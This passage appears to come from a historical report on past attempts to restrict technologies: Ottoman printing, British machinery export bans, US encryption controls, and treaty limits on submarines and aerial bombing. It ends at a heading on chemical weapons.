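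Weak sales after the licence suggest that a ban had not been holding back a large demand for printed books. Between 1729 and 1742 Müteferrika printed 12,500 copies of seventeen works, an average of about 735 copies each, and many sold poorly. His successors produced one reprint before the press closed. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real beginning of printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire to the nineteenth century. Imported books had also sold poorly. The Medici press in Rome printed Avicenna's *Canon of Medicine* in Arabic in 1593, and a French scholar later saw a copy that an Istanbul bookseller had been unable to sell for a long time, although handwritten copies cost far more. An eighteenth-century inventory in Florence still listed 810 unsold copies.

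European books in Arabic type may have sold poorly because the type looked ugly to readers used to good calligraphy and the texts were full of mistakes. Müteferrika had better texts, but he was not allowed to sell religious works, which may have been the ones most people wanted. His sales therefore show that a licence for dictionaries and histories was not enough to start a printing industry, but not whether a licence for all books would have been.

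### A ruler's reasons for blocking printing

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, assume that the sultans restricted printing and try to explain why they would turn down a technology that made their subjects richer but adopt guns so quickly. They argue that a ruler cares about his own revenue, which depends on people accepting his right to rule.

In the model, a society produces a surplus S₀. The ruler taxes it at a rate t but loses a fraction δ of the revenue to corruption and collection costs, so he keeps a share β₀ = (1 − δ)t of the surplus. Some groups legitimise him. Clergy, for example, can tell people that God wants them to obey. This makes people more willing to pay, which lowers δ and raises the ruler's share.

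Now a new technology arrives. Let θ stand for how productively the ruler allows people to use it, from 1 for no use up to θ* for the most productive use. The surplus becomes S₀θ. But the technology also affects the ruler's legitimacy, so his share becomes β₀e^(γθ), where γ is positive if the technology strengthens his legitimacy and negative if it weakens it. His revenue is the product of the two:

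R(θ) = β₀S₀θe^(γθ)

The slope of this function has the same sign as 1 + γθ, so allowing more use raises revenue only while γθ is greater than −1. This gives three outcomes:

- If γ is greater than −1/θ*, revenue rises all the way to θ*, and the ruler allows the technology freely.
- If γ is between −1 and −1/θ*, revenue peaks at θ = −1/γ. The ruler allows some uses and forbids the rest.
- If γ is less than −1, revenue falls from the start, and the ruler suppresses the technology.

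Suppose, with made-up numbers, that free use of the technology would double the surplus, so θ* = 2, and that the ruler collects 100 if he suppresses it.

| γ | Ruler's best policy | Revenue under that policy | Revenue under free use |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Free use | 164 | 164 |
| −0.8 | Limit use to θ = 1.25 | 102 | 90 |
| −1.5 | Suppress | 100 | 45 |

Under free use, society is equally productive in every row, but in the last row free use cuts the ruler's income by more than half. If he also has to pay for enforcement, he will usually restrict the technology less.

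Coşgel and colleagues apply this to three groups that supported the sultan. Religious scholars gave him much of his legitimacy, and mass printing threatened it, so γ was strongly negative. Guns strengthened the army, which made γ positive. By the eighteenth century the sultan had other sources of legitimacy, such as provincial notables, so he could allow printing. More than a century before Gutenberg, European rulers had already come to depend less on the church, so they had little reason to stop the press. The scribes' guild of Paris, which was only protecting its own trade, delayed printing there by just twenty years.

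### What survives without a formal ban

The model requires only that a sultan could have had more printing and chose to have less, not that a decree threatened readers with death. He could have limited printing by refusing permission or by letting people know that a request would be unwelcome. The restriction on Arabic type that Roman described, if it was real, fits the middle outcome well. Books in Arabic script competed with Muslim scholars, but the sultan could tolerate books in Hebrew and Armenian because they did not. The exclusion of religious books from the 1727 licence fits the same pattern.

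The assumption about the scholars is more doubtful. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) describes how closely they were involved in printing from the start. Three judges and the head of a Sufi lodge supervised Müteferrika's texts. Two senior judges took over his press after he died in 1747, and another high-ranking scholar became the first director of the centralised state press in 1831. These people evidently saw printing as a source of work and prestige.

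Coşgel and colleagues could reply that all of this happened after 1727, when by their own account the sultan depended less on the scholars, and that earlier scholars had more to lose. A report of 1747 offers some support for this. It says that an attempt to set up a press under Mehmed IV (reigned 1648–1687) failed because scribes and scholars opposed it. But the objection it records is that printed books would be cheaper and put scribes out of work. That is an ordinary interest group protecting its income, as in Paris, and can be explained without a theory of legitimacy.

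The model also assumes that printing would have produced a large gain. If few people could read Turkish and those who could preferred manuscripts, then θ* was only a little above 1, and a sultan who did nothing gave up almost no revenue. Nobody would have needed to block printing, because hardly anybody would have been trying to print. To tell this explanation apart from the model's, historians would need records of people who applied to print in Arabic script before 1727 and were refused. Istanbul Tarihi mentions a few such stories, including one in which the authorities threw an English businessman's equipment into the sea and then compensated him, but describes them as impossible to verify.

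## Export bans on British machinery and American encryption

Britain during the Industrial Revolution and the United States in the 1990s tried to keep a technology from foreigners while letting their own people use it, unlike the shogunate and the sultans, who supposedly restricted a technology among their own subjects. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of workers who understood it, and the United States restricted the export of strong encryption. Both relaxed their rules after foreign firms had begun to sell substitutes.

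### The laws on artisans and machines

Parliament first banned the export of machinery in 1696, with an act covering machines for making silk stockings. William Gladstone, the minister responsible for trade, quoted the act in 1843 when he asked the House of Commons to repeal the last of the export bans on machinery. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said people had once thought Britain could keep machine-making to itself.

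An act of 1719 aimed to keep skilled workers in Britain. According to a history published by Grove Atlantic, the main worry then was losing iron founders and watchmakers, and foreign spies turned to textiles after mid-century. From 1774 Parliament extended the export ban to cotton machinery, then to equipment for working iron and steel, and to models and plans.

The government summarised the penalties in the London Gazette in April 1814, in a notice that Luddite Bicentenary's *12th April 1814* (2014) transcribes.

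| Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Recruiting a skilled worker to go abroad | £500 per worker and a year in prison, doubled for a repeat offence |
| Practising a trade abroad and ignoring an official warning to come home within six months | Loss of all property in Britain, of the right to inherit and of the king's protection |
| Shipping banned tools or machines | Loss of the goods and £200 |
| Knowingly carrying them, as a ship's captain | £100 |
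| Knowingly letting them through, as a customs officer | £100 and loss of the post |

Unlike canon 29, these laws rewarded people for enforcing them. An officer who seized banned tools kept half the proceeds of their sale, and anyone who sued an offender could collect half the fine. Even so, the Gazette reprinted the warning in June 1817, including the complaint that workers were leaving illegally.

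### How workers and machines got out

Skilled workers were hard to stop because they looked like any other passenger. Samuel Mearbeck, who emigrated with his cutlery tools, wrote to his mother in 1817 that customs officers in Boston had asked how he left England without swearing a false oath. He quoted them a satirical poem that puts the blame for an oath on whoever demands it, and they laughed and wrote it down. Jeremy (1977) prints the letter in *Damming the Flood* but knows of few other documented cases of artisans who perjured themselves.

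The best-known emigrant is Samuel Slater. *Path Dependence and the Origins of Cotton Textile Manufacturing in New England* (Rosenbloom, 2002) describes how two Rhode Island merchants, William Almy and Moses Brown, bought several machines based on Richard Arkwright's water frame, which spun cotton by water power, but could hardly get them to work. In 1789 they hired Slater, who knew the technology at first hand, and he built the first water-powered spinning mill in the United States. Many others went to France. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* cites an 1824 newspaper report that about 16,000 British artisans had registered in Paris in the previous two years.

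A parliamentary committee concluded in 1824 that no law was likely to stop a determined artisan from leaving. Its resolutions, printed in Hansard, also mention workers who wanted to come home but stayed abroad because they wrongly believed they would be punished. Parliament repealed the emigration laws that year but kept the ban on exporting machinery, though the Board of Trade could now license exceptions.

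In 1826 the minister William Huskisson said he would license exports of bulky machines containing a lot of raw material but restrain those whose value lay in their ingenuity. In a debate of February 1841, recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, the MP Emerson Tennent complained that officials were in effect judging machines by weight. Officials also let exporters freely send out "tools", including the planing machines and lathes used to make other machines, so foreigners could buy the means of making the banned machinery. Exporters could get licences for the machines that prepared cotton for spinning but not for those used in the later stages, which gave foreign buyers a reason to get the rest from smugglers.

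Smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately or under false names. One exporter boasted of shipping five hundred spiral cutters, used to trim the surface of woollen cloth, as "chaff cutters", a farm tool. Another told the Board of Trade that his machine would leave the country within twenty-four hours, with or without a licence. According to a pamphlet by the machine-makers, smuggling added 10 to 25 per cent to the price of small machinery and 40 to 50 per cent to that of bulky machinery, with an average of 25 per cent for a whole cotton mill.

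Customs officers had little chance of stopping these exports. Gladstone explained that they could still seize smuggled brandy after it had passed the port, but they couldn't seize a machine once it had left the country. When they seized part of a machine, it was useless to anyone without the rest, so the owner often bought it back for almost nothing and exported it.

### Did the ban delay anyone?

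Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, cite Jeremy's article as evidence that England failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its industrial technology. Jeremy claims more narrowly in his abstract that the policy became increasingly contradictory and harder to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. Smuggling shows that some machines got out despite the ban, but the ban could still have delayed the technology's spread.

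American evidence suggests that Britain's export ban slowed the spread of its machinery at first. Two spinning jennies, which were simple hand-powered machines, were running in Philadelphia within five years of the British patent of 1770. The water frame was patented in 1769, but Americans took about twenty years to get it working properly. Rosenbloom thinks the export ban and the lack of written descriptions meant Americans could get it only by hiring someone who could rebuild it. The ban may therefore explain some of the extra fifteen years, though the water frame was also harder to build.

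After Slater arrived, the ban mattered much less. The United States still had only 8,000 cotton spindles in 1807, when Britain had millions, but Rosenbloom attributes this to scarce capital, scarce skilled labour and small markets rather than ignorance. An American trade embargo from December 1807 and war with Britain from 1812 then cut off most imports of British cloth, and the cotton used by American mills rose from about 1,000 bales in 1805 to 90,000 in 1815. This supports Rosenbloom's explanation, because the British export laws were in force throughout and so can't have been the main obstacle before 1807.

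In Europe the ban worked more like a tax. Gladstone estimated in 1843 that foreign manufacturers were paying 20 to 30 per cent more than British ones for machines of equal quality. Repeal would save them only 5 to 10 per cent, because they would still have to pay for transport and import duty on British machines. Machinery made up at most 5 per cent of the value of the finished goods, so on these figures the ban made foreign cloth no more than about half a per cent more expensive.

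Gladstone wanted repeal, so he had a motive to make the advantage look small. Tennent gave a less favourable example, a linen-yarn mill in Ghent that cost about £8 per spindle when a better one in Belfast would have cost £4 10s to £5. If machinery again accounted for 5 per cent of the value of the goods, this difference would add 3 or 4 per cent to their price. That estimate may be too high, because the Ghent mill had room for 50 per cent more spindles and its cost may include the extra space. Science Norway's account of two Norwegians who hurried to Manchester once Britain opened up also hints at delay, since they would have had little reason to hurry if they could easily have bought the machines before.

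The ban also encouraged competitors. Belgium exported £69,000 worth of machinery in 1834 and £236,000 worth in 1838, although 1838 was an unusually speculative year. An Italian buyer told Gladstone that he had sent his orders to Belgium because of the British law. In Zurich, manufacturers reportedly stopped making cotton machinery after Britain began to license its export, because they could not compete with Lancashire.

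British machine-makers therefore had good reason to campaign against the ban, which protected the cotton masters at their expense. The MP Charles Hindley still thought the government could enforce it. He proposed requiring machine-makers to list every machine they built, since workmen and neighbours always knew when one was meant for export. This might have worked better than searching ships, but it would have meant policing the workshops of an industry that wanted to export. Parliament repealed the ban that August.

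Jeremy later concluded, in *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, that secretiveness was the greatest barrier to the spread of the industry's technology. Manufacturers who hid their methods from neighboring mills also hid them from foreigners, without needing a law to do so.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were armies, diplomats and spies, and the United States put it on the same export list as weapons. By the early 1990s ordinary software firms wanted to sell it. A 1992 compromise let them easily get permission to export programs with keys of up to 40 bits.

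A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each additional bit doubles the number. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold an American edition with 128-bit keys and an international edition with 40-bit keys. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message protected by the international edition in about eight days. He did it by trying keys on computers he had access to at work, a method that would have been hopeless against a 128-bit key.

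In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let anyone with a computer protect email with strong encryption. Copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

The rules treated printed code differently from code on a disk. In 1994 the State Department decided that Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* could leave the country but that a disk containing the book's code could not. The following year MIT Press published a book of PGP's source code, the text that programmers write and computers translate into a working program. In 1997 volunteers in Europe legally rebuilt a newer version of the program by scanning printed copies of its code.

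The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the distinction in court in 1995. As a graduate student he had written an encryption program, and officials had told him that he needed an arms export licence to publish it. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and a panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999. The full appeals court withdrew that decision in order to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules first, so Bernstein's victory never became binding precedent.

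### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip as an alternative to weak encryption. The chip would encrypt telephone calls with a strong 80-bit cipher, and two government agencies would each hold half of a key that could decrypt the calls. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves. Firms could also export Clipper products more easily than other products with strong encryption.

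Along with each call, the chip sent a block of data containing the call's key in a form that only the government could read. The receiving chip worked only if the block passed a 16-bit checksum. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, pointed out in 1994 that 16 bits allow only 65,536 values, so a user could generate random blocks until one passed. This took about forty minutes on average with the equipment he tested. The user could then use the government's strong cipher without giving the police a usable key. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government soon abandoned the chip.

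### Why code was harder to hold, and why firms objected

According to Sandberg, the encryption controls failed largely because code was portable and trade on the internet was growing. A smuggler in 1840 had to take a loom apart, bribe or deceive people at a port and charge a customer for the risk, whereas a copy of PGP cost nothing to make and could be sent abroad in minutes. Almy and Brown also needed Samuel Slater's expertise because they could not run the Arkwright machines they owned, but anyone who copied PGP had a working program.

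The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reached a similar view in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Its committee thought the controls had worked reasonably well for hardware and much less well for software, and recommended relaxing but not abolishing them.

American software firms were in much the same position as the machine-makers of Lancashire. They had to weaken the products they sold abroad, which meant either maintaining two versions or selling the weak one at home too, as some did to save money. Foreign competitors had no such problem. Lance Hoffman and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The cotton masters had supported the British ban, but hardly any American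 industry gained from the encryption controls, which protected the work of spies and police.

The US government loosened its controls on encryption exports in two main steps. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the weapons list to the ordinary trade rules, and let firms export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In January 2000 it allowed the export of retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review.

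### What the controls gained and what they cost

Defenders of the controls can accept that any competent spy could have downloaded PGP, because the agencies cared about the encryption built into ordinary products. Most people never install special software, and criminals often don't bother to either. Because of the controls, for much of the 1990s the standard browser outside North America came with encryption that the National Security Agency could presumably break with ease. Judged by use, the controls were a partial success for several years.

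It is harder to say how much strong encryption people would have used without the controls. About half of the web pages people loaded were still unencrypted at the start of 2017, seventeen years after the main relaxation. Cost and indifference clearly held encryption back too, and must have in the 1990s.

The cost of the controls lasted longer than the controls themselves. Programmers had built "export-grade" options into the software that secures web connections, so that American servers could talk to foreign browsers. After 2000 nobody needed these options, but many servers continued to support them. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which worked as follows:

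1. A browser asks a website for a strong connection, and an attacker between them changes the request to one for export-grade encryption.
2. The website replies with a weak 512-bit key.
3. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts this key although it never asked for one.
4. The attacker breaks the key, which took several hours and about $100 of rented computing, and can then read or alter the traffic.

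Roughly a third of secure websites were open to the attack when researchers announced it, and so were browsers from Apple and Google.

Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) described a related attack, Logjam. It exploited a flaw in the protocol, so it worked even when the browser had no programming error. Many servers used the same 512-bit number for their export-grade connections. After about a week of calculation on that number, an attacker could break each connection in about a minute. The researchers estimated that this exposed 7 per cent of the million most popular websites that offered secure connections. American users were also at risk, although the US government had required the weaker encryption only for foreigners.

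Governments still try to limit encryption, though they now tend to demand access rather than restrict exports. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. In response, Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain. In August American officials announced that Britain had dropped the demand, but by October newspapers were reporting a second order that covered only British users.

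## Limits on submarines and bombing from the air

The early twentieth-century rules on submarines and bomber aircraft banned certain uses of these weapons by states that already had them or could soon build them. The rules failed mainly because a commander who obeyed them lost most of the weapon's benefit, whereas the export bans failed because people evaded border controls.

### The prize rules

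Navies have long tried to cut off their enemies' trade. By 1900 a warship could lawfully fire on an enemy warship without warning, but the law treated merchant sailors as noncombatants. Under prize law, a warship had to order a merchant ship to stop and search it. If its crew found contraband, they could seize the cargo, and sometimes the ship, as a "prize". The warship's captain could sink the merchant ship in some circumstances, for example if he had no men to sail it to port or feared that the enemy would recapture it. But he first had to put the passengers, crew and papers in safety, according to a 1932 U.S. Naval Institute article.

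A cruiser could do all this at little risk, since few merchant ships could hurt it. A submarine depended on staying hidden, but it had to surface to stop a ship, which left it vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. It also had no room for the crew of a ship it sank.

Three precautions by the other side made the rules more dangerous still for a submarine:

- Guns allowed a merchant ship to fire on the submarine while it was giving its warning. A ship without guns could try to ram it.
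- Radio allowed the ship to report the submarine's position, which could bring warships while the search was still going on.
- Convoys put merchant ships under the protection of warships, so a submarine that surfaced to give a warning would face the escort. Both sides at Nuremberg accepted that a ship under escort lost its right to a warning.

In 1899 Russia proposed banning submarines. Other states voted this down, and many delegates thought submarines would be used only to defend coasts. The 1907 conference wrote rules for maritime war that did not mention submarines.

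### Germany's campaign of 1914 to 1917

German submarines, or U-boats, mostly kept to the prize rules in the first months of the First World War. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the few that attacked merchant ships fired a warning shot, searched the ship and made sure the crew was safe before sinking it. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, which in effect blockaded Germany. In February 1915 Germany retaliated by declaring a war zone around the British Isles, where it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed but Britain refused, partly on the grounds that submarines could not effectively follow the prize rules.

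Britain was partly responsible for that. It began arming merchant ships in 1913, and in 1914 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, assured Parliament that these ships were "not allowed to fight any ship of war". Their crews claimed the immunity of civilians, but the government's instructions told captains to fire on a submarine that was obviously pursuing them, even if it had not attacked, and allowed them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile.

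On 7 May 1915 a U-boat sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. After the United States protested this and a later sinking, Germany ordered its commanders in August not to sink passenger ships without warning and to provide for the safety of those on board. Attacks on merchant ships mostly died down for the rest of 1915, and in 1916 Germany alternated between attack and restraint. In January 1917 Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to break the stalemate, and in April the United States entered the war.

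The prize rules had some effect for about seventeen months, but mainly because the United States, a powerful neutral, insisted on them. Germany abandoned them once it thought a decisive campaign was worth a break with the United States.

### The treaties of 1922 to 1936

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing submarines. France and others replied that the problem was how states used them. The conference settled for a treaty that restated the prize rules, but it never took effect because France did not ratify it. A 1922 resolution also called for prosecuting people who broke the rules. Later agreements omitted this, as the defence noted at Nuremberg in a speech published by the Nuremberg Trials Project.

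The London Naval Treaty of 1930 repeated the rules, and Hansard (1935) records the text. Submarines had to obey the same law as surface ships. They could not sink a merchant ship before putting everyone on board in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only in suitable weather and near land or a rescuing ship. This part of the treaty had no time limit, and in November 1936 a separate protocol repeated it word for word so that more states could join. By July 1938 the protocol had eleven signatories, and 37 other countries had acceded, according to Hansard (1938).

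Germany had already accepted the rules in June 1935. When the First Lord of the Admiralty announced this in the Commons, the MP Aneurin Bevan asked whether a nation close to defeat would keep such a promise if breaking it could bring victory. The minister replied that this reasoning would mean "a policy of despair", under which nobody could make a treaty with anyone.

Bevan's doubt was reasonable, since submarines were no better at rescuing crews in 1936 than they had been in 1917. Britain had failed to get submarines abolished, but the rule it obtained came close to banning their main use, attacking merchant ships. Three American naval officers who observed the trial of Karl Dönitz, the former U-boat commander, concluded that the treaty "made effective submarine warfare against commerce impossible", and noted that it did not stop merchant ships from carrying guns or radios. Their condensed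 report appears in the Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states could instead have agreed to use submarines only against warships. This rule would have been simpler to understand and monitor, but it would have hurt Germany at least as much, because its surface fleet was too weak to cut off British trade.

### How the orders loosened from September 1939

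On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow the prize rules. Almost at once, a U-boat sank the passenger liner *Athenia* after mistaking it for an armed cruiser. The Germans falsified the submarine's log, which suggests they still wanted other countries to think they were obeying the rules.

The Nuremberg tribunal's judgment, reproduced by the history website PHDN, gives dates for many of the steps that followed, and the American officers' report adds others.

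| Date | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September 1939 | | Orders attacks on ships sailing without lights in the English Channel |
| 24 September | Announces that it will arm all merchant ships | Allows immediate attack on ships that use their radios when ordered to stop |
| 1 October | Announces that merchant ships have orders to ram U-boats if possible | |
| 17 October | | Orders attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships |
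| 29 October | | Allows attacks on passenger ships under escort |
| 17 November | | Allows attacks on armed passenger liners |
| 24 November | | Warns neutral ships that they are no longer safe around the British Isles |
| 1 January 1940 | | Orders attacks on Greek ships around Britain, and on all ships in part of the Bristol Channel |
| 6 January | | Orders attacks on all ships in part of the North Sea |
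| 18 January | | Allows sinking without warning near enemy coasts wherever it can blame a mine |

Dönitz argued that Germany was responding to British conduct at each step, and he had some evidence. British merchant ships had standing orders to report every submarine they saw, which made them scouts for the navy. Three days after announcing that it would arm these ships, Britain was also planning to fit the faster ones with anti-submarine depth charges.

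But retaliation against Britain does not explain why Germany attacked neutral ships and hid the attacks. U-boat captains had orders, in waters where a sinking could be blamed on a mine, to fire only when nobody would see the torpedo's wake and to falsify their logs. The American officers thought Germany was eager to escape the treaty and found it useful to look like the injured party. Both accounts may be right. British precautions made the rules dangerous to follow, and Germany wanted to be rid of them anyway.

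By the time of the order of 18 January, a neutral ship's safety depended more on its flag than on the protocol. The order exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships, which belonged to strong states that Germany had good reason not to provoke. Greece, by contrast, could do little about the attacks on its ships.

The United States abandoned the rules even faster. Its navy ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. *Du Protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl*, published on the French military history site Theatrum Belli, reports that the navy and its lawyers recognised that such warfare violated the protocol but prepared justifications for it.

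### Dönitz at Nuremberg

Rescuing survivors could endanger a submarine, as an incident in September 1942 showed. After U-156 torpedoed the British ship *Laconia*, its captain heard Italian prisoners of war, whose country was Germany's ally, calling for help. He ignored a standing order against rescue, took about 190 survivors on board and towed lifeboats. He also broadcast an appeal for help, promising not to attack any ship that came. Four days after the sinking, an American-designed bomber attacked the submarine and nearly sank it, although it was displaying a Red Cross flag. Dönitz then forbade his captains to rescue anyone in the water or even give them food, except when they needed a prisoner such as the ship's captain.

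The tribunal tried Dönitz partly for breaking the 1936 protocol. It did not find him guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships, but it found that he had broken the protocol by ordering his captains to sink neutral ships in the zones Germany had declared. It reasoned that states had known about such zones from the First World War and had made no exception for them in the protocol.

The judges also found that his orders against rescue broke the protocol. The defence argued that a submarine's own safety came first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. In a later part of the judgment on PHDN, the judges accepted that this might be so, but wrote that the captain then had to let the merchant ship pass "harmless before his periscope". Their reading of the protocol was correct, and it confirmed that a submarine that could not rescue crews could not lawfully sink most merchant ships.

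Even so, the tribunal did not base any of Dönitz's ten-year sentence on these breaches. It cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. It also cited written answers from the American admiral Chester Nimitz, who confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

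### The balloon declarations

The first international ban on bombing from the air covered a method that hardly worked. In 1849, Austrian troops besieging Venice released paper balloons carrying explosives, and some drifted back and exploded over the Austrians, according to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026). The same source reports that at the Hague conference of 1899, an American delegate, Captain Crozier, argued that balloons were so inaccurate that their explosives might fall on people uninvolved in the war. He expected the technology to improve, so he proposed a five-year ban. The conference agreed and widened the ban to include "other new methods of a similar nature".

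The declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and stopped applying if a state outside it joined the war. It expired in September 1905. By the next conference, in 1907, inventors had developed steerable airships and were rapidly improving aeroplanes. France led the world in military aviation and opposed renewing the ban, while Britain and the United States had almost no military aircraft. Twenty-seven of the 44 states adopted a new declaration that would last until the end of a third peace conference.

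France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia stayed out of the 1907 Hague ban on discharging explosives from balloons. Among the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified it, according to the introduction in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*. The ban therefore mainly covered states that had little to give up. As a substitute, the Hague conference extended an existing rule against attacking undefended towns to cover attacks by any means, including from the air.

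German airships and aeroplanes raided Britain 78 times in the First World War and killed about 1,400 people. Scharre and Lamberth write that Germany bombed cities despite the Hague prohibitions of 1899 and 1907, but the 1899 declaration had expired nine years before the war, and Germany never signed its successor. Only the rule on undefended towns remained, and it was easy to claim that a town had defences.

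### The draft air rules and British plans

In 1923 a commission of jurists at The Hague drafted a fuller set of rules. Aircraft could bomb only military targets, and only if they could do so without bombing civilians indiscriminately. The draft allowed more bombing near the front line. It never came into force, and a British minister explained that not all the powers concerned had agreed to it (Hansard, 1930).

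The draft had a similar weakness to the prize rules. Factories, ports and railway stations were in or near cities, and bombs were too inaccurate to hit only them. In *Air War and the Law of War*, Parks (1990) imagines bombers that fight their way to a target in a populated area and find that the defenders have hidden it with smoke. If the crews had to turn back, every defender would have a reason to make smoke. A country could then use a city's legal protection to help win the war, as it could with an armed merchant ship's.

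British planners faced this problem in 1938, when a committee under William Malkin, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, proposed strict limits on bombing. On land, aircraft could attack only troops, military stores and supply columns within fifty miles of friendly forces and, within ten miles, any other target that artillery could lawfully shell. They could bomb at night only to support land forces directly or to attack ships at sea. But the air force was planning 47 squadrons of heavy bombers that would fly only at night, and was preparing to attack German war industry far behind the front. The proposals would have made most of these plans illegal, and the government dropped the proposals.

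The historian Uri Bialer, whom Parks cites, found that the members of the British subcommittee behind this work all wanted a convention on bombing but expected it to break down soon after war began. They hoped the convention would protect Britain until it had as many bombers as Germany.

### From restraint to city bombing, 1939 to 1940

On 1 September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, as long as their opponents also refrained. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Hitler replied on 3 September, two days after German aircraft bombed Warsaw six times, according to Hansard (1943). Germany maintained that Warsaw was a lawful target because it had defences.

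Germany was much more careful with Britain than with Poland, and Hitler at first forbade air attacks even on British warships unless the British attacked first. Britain had a large bomber force, while Poland had hardly any means of retaliating and managed only one air raid on Germany, so the same promise protected Britain much better.

Britain also had practical reasons for restraint. The air-law specialist J. M. Spaight wrote in a confidential study of 1945 that "the less bombing there was, the better for us", because Britain feared for London and could not yet strike back equally hard. When the head of the air force issued strict bombing instructions in 1938, he predicted that they would not last long. In August 1939 the Air Council issued new instructions, which also limited bombing to military targets. That October the head of the air force announced that, because of German actions in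 Poland, the force was no longer bound by those instructions or by Roosevelt's appeal, and would now do whatever suited Britain. Britain still held back from bombing German industry for months, partly because it did not want to be the first to "take the gloves off".

Restraint then broke down in stages:

1. In May 1940 German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,000 civilians. Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead.
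2. Britain began bombing oil, railway and industrial targets in German cities. On 4 June it relaxed its instructions, which now required only "reasonable care to avoid undue loss of civil life". The bombers were so inaccurate that they were in practice bombing the cities indiscriminately.
3. Germany responded with small raids on Britain. Its crews still had orders to hit only military and industrial targets, and Hitler kept for himself the decision to order terror attacks as reprisals.
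4. On 24 August several German bombers got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake.
5. Britain retaliated by bombing Berlin.
6. Hitler threatened in a speech to eradicate British cities, and Germany began the Blitz, its long bombing campaign against London.

Both sides went on to bomb civilians to break their morale. During the war, bombing killed 51,509 people in Britain, according to figures in Parks, and estimates for Germany range from about 250,000 to more than 600,000.

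In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre and Lamberth attribute the escalation to accident, miscalculation and emotion, since each side believed it was retaliating. The error of 24 August clearly mattered, because Hitler had kept his bombers away from central London until then. But Britain had already been bombing German cities for three months, and crews who could barely find a city at night were bound to make more mistakes. The stray bombs probably brought the Blitz forward rather than causing it. Scharre and Lamberth conclude more generally that rules are harder to keep if armed forces can break them by accident.

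Britain and Germany spared each other's cities for about eight months after their promises of 1939. That delay is weak evidence that the promises worked, because British records suggest that Britain would have held back anyway, since it feared for London and worried about neutral opinion. Roosevelt's appeal may have helped by giving both governments a common line to observe, but it is hard to credit it with much more, because Germany still bombed Warsaw in September 1939.

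### The rules in later law

None of these failures led states to repeal the rules. The 1936 submarine protocol is still in force and has 53 parties, according to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936*. The balloon declaration of 1907 also remains formally in force, because the third peace conference that would have ended it never met. The US War Department announced in May 1942 that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed", but the United States never formally withdrew.

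The declaration has become slightly more relevant because Ukraine has used cheap balloons to carry explosives and attack drones into Russia, though neither country is a party to it. The United States and China are both parties, so it could in theory apply to a war between them if no outside state joined in. Ted Richard, an American military lawyer, recommends in his Lieber Institute article that the United States withdraw so that it can use such balloons itself.

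The draft air rules of 1923 have had more influence than either. According to the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, states never ratified them, but large parts now count as customary law, which binds every state. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also limits the civilian harm an attack may cause. Parks, a US Army lawyer, thought its wording was too vague to enforce, and the United States declined to join it.

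Better technology has probably made the rules on bombing easier to accept. An air force with guided bombs can often destroy a factory without the district around it, so it can follow the rules and still get much of the benefit of bombing. Submarines have had no comparable improvement, since they still have no room for a merchant ship's crew and still reveal their position when they surface.

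## The bans on chemical and biological weapons

The 1899 Hague conference that banned bombing from balloons also banned shells filled with poison gas. Both sides in the First World War still used gas on a huge scale. In the Second World War, air forces burned whole cities, but the main powers in Europe kept their gas in storage. States have since destroyed every chemical weapon they declared. Chemical weapons are therefore the strongest counterexample to the view that bans on weapons fail.

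### The gas declaration and the cylinders at Ypres

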